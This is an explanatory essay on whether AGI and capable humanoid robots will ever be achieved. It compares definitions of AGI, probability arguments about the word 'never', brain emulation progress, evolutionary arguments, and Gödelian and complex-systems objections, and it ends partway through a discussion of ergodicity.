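# Will AGI and Capable Humanoid Robots Ever Be Achieved? The Case For and Against Ruling Out "Neither"

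## What "AGI", "capable humanoid robot" and "neither" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks at about human level or better. A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American, Musser writes that the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, describes investors putting billions into humanoids. Much of the public argument about the two technologies is about when they will arrive. Whether they will ever exist is a different question, and one possible answer is that neither will.

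Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, in a paper on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain and could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as a book title, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Its meaning has since changed. Musser writes that machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions but still lack essential faculties by others. Anyone who claims that AGI will never be achieved therefore has to specify which definition they mean.

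### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on jobs, so it leaves out abilities with no clear price, such as artistic creativity. It doesn't specify whether "work" includes physical work, or whether the systems must actually be doing the jobs or merely be able to. The second question matters because if AGI has to be at work in the economy, licensing laws or customers' tastes could keep it from ever "existing", even with every ability in place. OpenAI has also used a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the company's AGI mission without defining the term. Altman had predicted in 2024 that people would "probably not agree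 on the month or even the year" of its arrival, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports.

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which rates performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, from Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better) through Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th) and Exceptional (the 99th) to Superhuman (better than everyone). Generality is the breadth of tasks on which the system performs that well. They rate AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as general but only Emerging. Morris and colleagues think that most earlier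 writers had Competent AGI in mind, and they match OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. They rate systems on what they can do, whether or not anyone has deployed them.

The generality scale is crude, with only two positions, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five degrees of breadth instead. The levels are still useful here because they split "AGI will never exist" into several claims of different strength. Denying that Competent AGI will ever exist means denying every level above it too, whereas someone who denies only superhuman AGI may still expect machines that do every office job as well as the people doing it now. *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists an even more demanding definition, on which AI must beat the smartest humans at all human cognitive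 skills, and saying that AGI in that sense will never exist is a fairly weak claim.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its measure, drawn from human intelligence testing, covers ten abilities worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. A score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. The scores date from October 2025, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

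Under this definition, a sceptic has to name only one ability that machines will never acquire. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be seriously impaired because it has no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) builds on this concern and treats general intelligence as adequacy across all the abilities, because people with one extreme deficiency usually struggle to function.

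Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applied five families of definition to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on capability levels, psychometric scores or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions the answer stayed open because evidence that machines were replacing labour was lacking. One person chose the definitions, did the scoring and ran the test, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results are better evidence that definitions conflict than of how capable machines are now.

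Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that a claim about AGI is undefined until someone fixes the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. In Majumdar's notation the generality of an agent $A$ is

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}[\Pi(\tau, A; B)]$$

Here $\tau$ is a task drawn from the distribution $\mu$, $\Pi$ is the agent's score on it, and $B$ is the budget of computing, memory, practice, time and outside tools. Generality is an average score over a stated mix of tasks. Under this definition, "AGI will never exist" means that the average stays below some threshold for every agent anyone ever builds. Changing the mix of tasks or the budget changes the claim.

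This complaint about loose talk is fair, but it matters less for whether these machines will ever arrive than for when. Moving the bar from the 50th percentile to the 99th may shift the date by decades, but it changes the answer to "ever" only if progress stops for good somewhere between the two. That could plausibly happen with consciousness or with the body. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a programmed computer that really has a mind. Someone who includes that in the definition of AGI can keep saying "never" whatever the machines do, since researchers have no agreed way to check whether a machine has a mind.

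### Definitions that need a body

Most definitions of AGI cover only non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its actuators and sensors. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

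Other writers do require a body. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI claims, proposed five tests of general intelligence, one of which is working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. It is a variant of the "coffee test" of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's home. Google DeepMind has moved slightly toward this view. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties and list motor control, meaning control of a body or of robotic actuators, under one of them. Morris and colleagues doubt that the OpenAI charter implies robots, because OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since a company can close a division without changing its definition of AGI.

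The choice of definition has a large effect on "neither". If AGI must be able to do an adult's physical work, it cannot arrive without a capable robot of some kind, so a permanent failure to build one would be enough to make "neither" true. The robot need not be humanoid, since a wheeled robot cook would satisfy Marcus. From here on, "AGI" refers only to intellectual tasks, so a failure in robotics does not by definition rule out AGI. This sense is close to Competent AGI on the DeepMind scale, but it covers the full range of intellectual tasks, while Morris and colleagues require only most of them.

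### What counts as a capable humanoid robot

A capable humanoid robot is a roughly human-shaped machine that can do the ordinary physical work of an adult, in places nobody has prepared for it, reliably and without a remote operator. A fair test would be to leave one in an unfamiliar flat for a month to cook, clean the bathroom, fold the laundry and take the bins down.

Being able to walk or run is not enough to make a humanoid robot capable. On 3 December 2026 one walked down Fifth Avenue in New York, according to Digital Journal's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* (2026), and Fortune has reported that another ran a half marathon faster than any person ever has, in an all-robot race in China. These are real feats of balance and motor performance, but a running robot touches only the ground, and a dancing one can repeat a sequence that engineers fixed beforehand.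 Housework requires handling things of unknown weight and slipperiness, in an order nobody wrote down. Roboticists call this skill dexterity, and it draws on touch as well as sight. Staged videos are even weaker evidence of capability. *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026) notes that the robots doing backflips and synchronised dances are usually either controlled remotely by a person or preprogrammed for the stunt and otherwise useless. Manufacturers know that performing is different from being useful, and *Humanoids will have their 'GPT-3.5' moment within 5 years* (Ang, 2026) describes Chinese firms racing to find real uses in hotels and factories while their dance shows grab headlines.

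"In places nobody has prepared" and "reliably" rule out much more. International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026) reports that the Chinese startup Spirit AI puts its robots' success rate at 90% on simple tasks in structured living rooms. If that figure is accurate, a robot given twenty such tasks a day would fail at two of them on average. If the failures are independent, it would get through a day without a mistake about one time in eight ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). A household would not put up with that for long, even on simple tasks. Unfamiliar tasks are a further problem. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, describes today's most advanced systems as able to do complex tasks they have seen before but highly likely to fail outside their training data.

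Sales figures do not establish whether capable humanoid robots exist either, because companies can put robots to work before they are autonomous. RethinkX, a think tank that expects machines to disrupt labour, points out that this is possible through teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance and supplies the intelligence it lacks. A firm could therefore sell a million humanoids without any of them qualifying as capable. The Morgan Stanley projection of nearly a billion humanoids by 2050, relayed by *Media Monitor*, could come true with machines that each do one job in one warehouse. Conversely, a single prototype that passed the month in the flat would show that capable humanoid robots exist, even if it was very expensive and no more were sold.

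### The four outcomes

People who discuss AGI and humanoid robots together often ask which will come first. In an August 2025 Forbes column, Lance Eliot distinguished three possibilities: AGI arrives first, humanoid robots arrive first, or both arrive together. In all three, both technologies eventually arrive. Without that assumption, there are four possible outcomes: both arrive, only AGI does, only humanoid robots do, or neither does.

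| Outcome | AGI | Capable humanoid robots | What people would live with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | At some time | At some time | Machines for desk work and for housework |
| AGI only | At some time | Never | Software that can design a house, and no humanoid able to build it |
| Robots only | Never | At some time | Humanoids that cook, clean and carry, with people doing the hardest thinking |
| Neither | Never | Never | Tools that are excellent at some things and never general |

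"Robots only" has some support from RethinkX, which calls it a myth that the disruption of labour requires AGI.

"Neither" is the easiest of the four to refute. It claims that AGI will never arrive and that capable humanoid robots will never arrive, so the arrival of either, even once, would make it false. If AGI arrived with OpenAI's model Astra, as the company suggested in September 2026 it may have, then "neither" is already false, whatever happens with robots. No single event could confirm "neither", except one that ended all further attempts to build both technologies. Its probability can't be higher than that of the less probable of its two claims, and how much lower it is depends on how closely the two technologies are linked.

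### "Never" and "not soon"

Suppose that each year, a technology that has not yet arrived has a 1% chance of arriving. The probability that it is still missing after 30 years is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. After 300 years it is about 5%, and it keeps falling towards zero. Someone who believed this should think the technology unlikely to arrive within a working life but nearly certain to arrive eventually.

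For "never" to have a meaningful probability, the yearly chance must shrink fast enough that its sum over an endless future is finite. If it starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the sum is 0.2, and the probability of "never" is about 82%. In the first few years, a shrinking chance looks almost the same as a constant one. Evidence for "never" therefore has to be evidence of something that keeps reducing the chance, such as a law of nature that rules out every route, costs that nobody will ever pay, a lasting ban, or the disappearance of the people who were trying.

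A missed deadline is mostly evidence about the person who set it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed in January 2026 that humanoid robots would match human-level ability within the year, according to *Media Monitor*. If the year ends without such a robot, that will be strong evidence against Huang's forecast but only slight evidence for "never". A technology with a steady 1% chance of arriving each year has a 74% chance of still being absent after 30 years, while one that will never come is certain to be absent. Thirty years without it would therefore multiply the odds of "never" against that alternative by 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Only someone who had expected a quick arrival would need to revise their view much.

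Many statements that sound like "never" are about timing or method. Hendrycks and colleagues' forecast that a score of 100% is unlikely covers only the next year. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in January 2026, according to *Media Monitor*, that no company building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful, which is a claim about what the companies know today. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, has called Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. But in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks also expects plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years. He expects them to look like neither today's humanoids nor humans, so whether they would count as capable humanoid robots depends partly on how broadly "roughly human-shaped" is interpreted.

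## The case that both will arrive eventually

People who expect both technologies usually argue that machines with a person's mental and physical abilities are possible, and that people who keep trying will eventually build what is possible. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

### Nature has already produced both

A human brain does the full range of human intellectual tasks, and a human body does an adult's physical work. As far as anyone can tell, both are ordinary matter obeying ordinary physical laws, so those laws must allow matter to have these abilities. This argument is called the existence proof. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the situation to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before any person managed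 it.

The proof is solid, but it covers only brains and hands that grow from living cells. It leaves open whether engineers can get the same abilities out of silicon, motors and plastic, and whether they will ever work out how. The philosopher David Chalmers observes in *The Singularity* (2010) that the standard way to create human-level intelligence today is biological reproduction, and parents don't need to understand brains to use it.

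Octopuses, crows and elephants use tools with their arms, beaks and trunks, which is also some evidence that skilled handling doesn't depend on the exact anatomy of the human hand. But none of them could do household work such as cleaning a bathroom, and they are all made of living tissue, so they don't show whether motors and artificial sensors would be enough.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers turns the existence proof for the mind into an argument with three premises:

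1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that, unless something prevents it, we will have AI at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI, within centuries. The argument relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. In 2010, Chalmers said that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise, but that its arrival before 2100 was more likely than not.

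Defeaters are whatever stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention, and sorts them into motivational defeaters (nobody wants it enough) and situational ones (circumstances get in the way). A shortage of resources is a borderline case, because people who lack the resources to build something arguably never had the capacity to build it. Since the argument concludes only that AGI will exist "absent defeaters", someone can accept all of it and still think AGI will never exist.

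Critics have attacked each premise. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought exceeds anything a computer can do. Chalmers replies that an AI needn't be a computer in the classical sense. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system that relies on unusual quantum processes, and if so, engineers could in principle build something that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour, as most definitions of AGI do. The argument could still fail if something non-physical steers the brain and nobody can reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for that but doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

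### Can a computer simulate any physical system?

The premise that people will be able to emulate the brain rests partly on the claim that computers can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy. The physicist David Deutsch (1985) argued for a strong version of this claim in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had conjectured that one idealised computer, the universal Turing machine, can compute everything that people would naturally regard as computable. Deutsch restated this as the physical law that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the original system. Operating by finite means requires each step to involve only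 a finite part of the machine and to follow a rule that someone could write down in full.

A Turing machine fails this test in classical physics. A classical object can be in a continuum of states, while the possible inputs to a Turing machine form a list that one could count through. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and proved that it can perfectly simulate any physical system with a finite-dimensional state space, which means roughly a system with a finite number of distinguishable states. Real objects seem to be like this. If the thermodynamics of black holes is right, a system inside a surface of area $A$ has at most

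$$N(A) = \exp\left(\frac{A c^3}{4 \hbar G}\right)$$

distinguishable states, where $c$ is the speed of light, $\hbar$ the reduced Planck constant and $G$ the gravitational constant. For a tenth of a square metre, enough to enclose a brain, the exponent is about $10^{68}$. That is finite, but nobody will ever simulate a brain at that level of detail, so any practical emulation has to leave almost everything out.

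Deutsch called the principle empirical, with the same standing as the laws of thermodynamics, and wrote that whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. In a later essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argued more boldly that AGI "must be possible" because computation is universal, even though the field had made no progress in six decades.

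The principle guarantees that a suitable program exists, but not that anyone will find it or own a computer large enough to run it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object that nobody can model a system as complex as the brain mathematically. The principle also supports AGI much more strongly than humanoid robots, because a simulated brain can prove a real theorem but a simulated hand can't wash a real plate. For a robot, universality covers only the controller, so the existence proof is the only support for the claim that a suitable body is possible.

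### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes. It counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of any animal's brain. The table combines the report's survey with later results.

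| Animal | Wiring map | Models so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* (about 300 neurons) | Complete, about ten versions | Virtual worms that reproduce some basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly (about 140,000 in the brain) | Complete, for both sexes | Whole-brain model with simplified neurons that predicts feeding and grooming circuits |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, checking under way in 2025 | Mostly single circuits, such as one for eye movement |
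| Mouse (about 70 million) | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Whole cortex at rest, on a supercomputer |
| Human (about 86 billion) | A cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Human-scale runs with simplified neurons, as feasibility tests |

Brain mapping is moving quickly. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. In September 2026, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) added a male's brain and nerve cord, with 166,691 neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls the male map the largest brain map to date.

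Turning a map into a working animal is much harder. In March 2026 the chief executive of the startup Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", after the company released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains what the video showed. The brain model had about 140,000 simplified neurons and ran in steps of 15 milliseconds. Eon translated the activity of a few hand-picked neurons into commands such as "turn left" or "groom", and controllers trained in advance moved the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control the legs, and the model included none of them. A short script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly called the fly a work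 in progress.

Researchers mainly lack data on how the mapped neurons behave. As of 2025, nobody had recorded the individual spikes of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, but recorded too slowly to catch most spikes. Most maps also omit the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another, and most models omit the chemical signals that change how whole circuits work. Nobody knows which of these details an emulation needs.

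The worm is the hardest case for Chalmers. Its wiring has been available since 1986, and it has only about 300 neurons. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* sets a reasonable standard, which is that a simulated worm should react to a poke or a light as the real worm would, without drifting into error over time. Current models don't meet it. These four decades of failure are only weak evidence that the task is out of reach, because thousands of people haven't been trying. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

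The falling cost of mapping neurons is a more hopeful sign. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of reconstructing one neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost over $8 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the cost of a human map down to roughly $100 billion. That projection may be optimistic, since mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than a young fish's. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that having people check a mouse map would by itself cost $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. Software has since taken over much of that checking.

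The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "a matter of when, not if", and probably a few decades away. One of the institute's scientists co-wrote the 2025 survey, so this view comes from within the field and is not an independent check. Stanford has started a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its feasibility and usefulness. A model trained to match recordings may also be a simulation rather than an emulation.

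None of these obstacles looks like a law of nature that forbids emulation. The closest is the difficulty of recording every neuron in a living mammal, which faces severe physical limits. Researchers hope to get around it by learning from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. If that inference fails, emulation could remain impossible for a very long time. Other routes to AGI would remain, including machine learning, the route AI companies are taking.

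### What evolution shows

Chalmers's evolutionary argument, which doesn't require anyone to copy a brain, starts from the premise that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically. If evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long, because they have foresight and evolution doesn't. So there will be AI before long unless something prevents it.

The weak point is the inference from "evolution did it" to "it can't be that hard". Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human ones, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life does. Either way, everyone able to ask the question will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet. Because of this observation selection effect,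 human existence may be no evidence of how lucky evolution had to be.

Whether it is uninformative depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a fair coin toss creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, if it lands heads, or a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000, if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. All of the people are in those rooms after heads but only 1% are after tails, so heads has a probability of 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses with more people in them. This multiplies the odds of tails by 100, making heads and tails equally likely.

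Under SIA, someone who started out equally confident in the two hypotheses should consider Non-hard Intelligence $10^{1000}$ times as likely as Hard Intelligence, a ratio that could overwhelm extremely strong contrary evidence. That should make people suspicious of SIA rather than confident about AI. By the same rule, anyone who gives an infinitely populated universe any chance at all would have to be certain of it. Under SSA, the fact that humans evolved doesn't favor either hypothesis, so choosing between them requires evidence that wasn't already guaranteed by the selection effect.

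Shulman and Bostrom find evidence in convergent evolution, where separate lineages develop the same ability independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also developed memory, visual communication and tool use. The crow lineage split from the human one about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch food without training. Human observers would exist whether or not crows were clever, so clever crows are evidence that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly capable brain isn't extremely difficult.

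The evidence has two gaps. All of these animals inherited a nervous system from their shared ancestor, so nervous systems themselves may have taken extraordinary luck to evolve. And no other lineage progressed from crow-level to human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first. In slides on the same problem, Shulman lists three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, getting there from the level of crows and chimps was a hard step, or the ancestral brain happened to be unusually easy to extend.

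The timing of human evolution also limits how many very improbable steps it is likely to have required. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. When several hard steps all happen within that period, they tend to spread out across it, so a planet that needed many of them would usually complete the last one near the end of it. Humans appeared after about 80% of Earth's habitable time. If seven hard steps were needed, only about $0.8^7$, or 21%, of the planets that completed them all would have done so that early, and with hundreds of steps almost none would. The model also implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees split. But it limits only the number of hard steps, so any single step could still be arbitrarily improbable.

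Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the evolutionary record is still consistent with intelligence being extremely difficult to evolve, but rules out many of the ways it could have been. So the evolutionary argument still holds, but in a weaker form. They are less hopeful about rerunning evolution on a computer. Simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second, compared with $10^{16}$ for the fastest supercomputer of the time. Avoiding evolution's inefficiencies might save 5 orders of magnitude or 25, and they had no good way to tell which.

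The selection effect weakens the wider case less than it first appears to. The existence proof holds even if the brain arose by a fluke. The emulation argument also holds, because copying the brain doesn't require repeating the search that produced it. More recently, engineers built GPT-5, which scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of human abilities. No selection effect guaranteed that result, because people would have been here to observe a score of zero. The score is evidence against the idea that workable algorithms for intelligence are extremely rare, but the abilities GPT-5 lacks may be the hard ones.

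### From possible to eventual

Plenty of possible things never happen. Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, summarises a talk in which Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, with no sign of its being imminent. That may sound like a contradiction, but the arithmetic allows it. Let $p_t$ be the chance that a technology arrives in year $t$ if it hasn't arrived before. The probability that it never arrives is

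$$P(\text{never}) = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty} (1 - p_t)$$

Since $1 - p \le e^{-p}$, this product is at most $e^{-\sum p_t}$. The probability of "never" is therefore zero if the yearly chances add up to infinity, however small each one is. If they add up to a finite number, and arrival isn't certain in any single year, the probability of "never" stays above zero.

That is why the constant 1% a year in the earlier example leaves no room for "never", while the chance that shrinks by 5% each year leaves an 82% probability that the technology never arrives. With the constant chance, the probability that it is still missing after 500 years is about 0.7%. A falling chance doesn't always leave room for "never", though. Suppose the chance is $1/(100+t)$, which also starts at about 1% but falls more and more slowly. The probability that the technology is still missing after $T$ years is then $100/(100+T)$,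 which still goes to zero. Someone who starts out unsure of the true rate and lowers their estimate a little after every year of failure can end up with this pattern.

| Yearly chance | Still missing after 30 years | After 500 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 74% | 0.7% | 0% |
| $1/(100+t)$ | 77% | 17% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, shrinks 5% a year | 85% | 82% | 82% |

The incentives of 2026 fit the first two rows better than the third. Investors have put trillions of dollars into AI and billions into humanoids. A machine that can do work people now get paid for would still be valuable after a failed attempt. Knowledge also accumulates, so a route can get easier before anyone completes it. Brain maps, for example, are getting cheaper. Investors losing patience for a decade or two wouldn't be enough to give the yearly chances a finite sum. Every later generation would also have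 to lose interest or find the way blocked, perhaps by a catastrophe or a permanent ban.

This is still a judgement, because the answer depends on the chances of success in the distant future, and nobody has data on those. Spending in 2026 is evidence about the next ten or twenty years but not much evidence about the year 2300, and investors have funded plenty of things that didn't work. It is also reasonable to argue that the chance shrinks over time, because researchers try the promising ideas first, so a long run of failures would suggest that only bad ideas are left. Chalmers concedes that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult by 2010, and that it wasn't obvious what lesson to draw. The case for humanoids is weaker still, since cheap machines of other shapes could take over the work and leave little reason to finish a human-shaped one.

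Someone who is 90% confident that the yearly chance stays at 1%, and gives the remaining 10% to the fast-shrinking chance, should put the probability that the technology never arrives at about 8%. Almost all of that 8% comes from the possibility that the yearly chance shrinks quickly. Raising the constant chance from 1% to 5% would bring the arrival forward by decades but leave the 8% unchanged.

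## The case that AGI is impossible in principle

Human brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so anyone who thinks AGI is impossible has to explain what stops a machine from having it too. The best-known attempts argue from the limits of formal proof, of mathematical modelling and of learning from data, or from the difference between machines and living things, without appealing to a soul. To support the claim that AGI will never be achieved, such an argument has to apply to every machine that anyone could build, and the ability it rules out has to be one that AGI needs.

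### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The oldest of these arguments starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so explicit that a computer could check any proof in them. Suppose a formal system $F$ can handle basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to write a sentence $G$ about whole numbers that is true exactly when $F$ has no proof of it. If $F$ had a proof of $G$, it could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving the opposite of $G$. Since $F$ is consistent, it has no proof of $G$, so $G$ is true. Every consistent system of this kind therefore has at least one truth it cannot prove. Adding that truth as a new axiom produces a larger system that cannot prove some other truth.

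The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books published in 1989 and 1994, used the theorem to argue that no program can match human mathematical insight. They suppose that some program $F$ can establish every mathematical truth that human mathematicians can. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that $G$ is true, but $F$ can't prove it, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument applies to any program $F$.

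The argument requires the mathematician to see that $G$ is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that $G$ is true if $F$ is consistent, and $F$ can prove that conditional too. To conclude that $G$ is true, the mathematician has to know that $F$ is consistent. But $F$ is, by hypothesis, a complete description of human mathematical reasoning, and people don't know that their own reasoning is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this reply in 1960, and history gives it some support. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from laws of logic that seemed self-evident, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that one of them led to a contradiction.

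Penrose's 1994 book, *Shadows of the Mind*, contains a second argument that tries to avoid this problem. It requires only that we be sure that human mathematical reasoning, at its most careful, never leads to falsehoods, so nobody has to inspect $F$. David Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that this certainty alone leads to a contradiction. In a simple version of the problem, someone who is certain that whatever they are certain of is true considers the sentence "I will never be certain of this sentence". If they became certain of it, it would be false. Since they trust their own certainty, they conclude that they will never be certain of it. But that is what the sentence states, so they have proved it and are now certain of it. The puzzle doesn't involve a computer, so the contradiction must come from the person's trust in their own certainty.

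In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem, arguing that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. The second option is easy to accept. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person could be a machine without being able to find out which one.

Even if the argument worked, it also wouldn't apply to most of what AGI means. It would show that a machine can't be certain of one special kind of mathematical truth about its own rules, but people don't need that certainty to practise law or design a bridge. A machine can also guess and make mistakes, as people do, and the theorem doesn't limit what it can guess correctly. Alan Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Penrose's own view also allows for a machine that uses the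 unusual physics he attributes to the brain.

### Systems that nobody can model

A more recent argument, from Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, rests on the mathematics of complex systems. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They claim more than most sceptics do, since they hold that machines will never match even the general intelligence of crows. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

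1. AGI would need technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They call a system "complex" if it exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes its own make-up over time, and behaves differently in different contexts. A computer chip may be complicated, with billions of parts, but engineers can write down the rules it follows.

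The two main replies to the argument are that physics allows computers to simulate brains and that AI systems keep getting higher scores on tests of general ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) answers both, and its case centres on a statistical idea called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one instance for a long time gives the same average as looking at many instances at once. For example, one die rolled a thousand times gives about the same average as a thousand dice rolled once.

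A gamble that they take from the physicist Ole Peters isn't. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average across many players grows by 5% a round:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

But a single player who keeps going will see about as many wins as losses. A win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so the typical growth factor per round is $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with 100 dollars and plays 100 rounds, the expected average is about 13,000 dollars, but the typical player ends with about 50 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few enormous winners account for nearly all of the average, so it is a very poor predictor of a single player's outcome.

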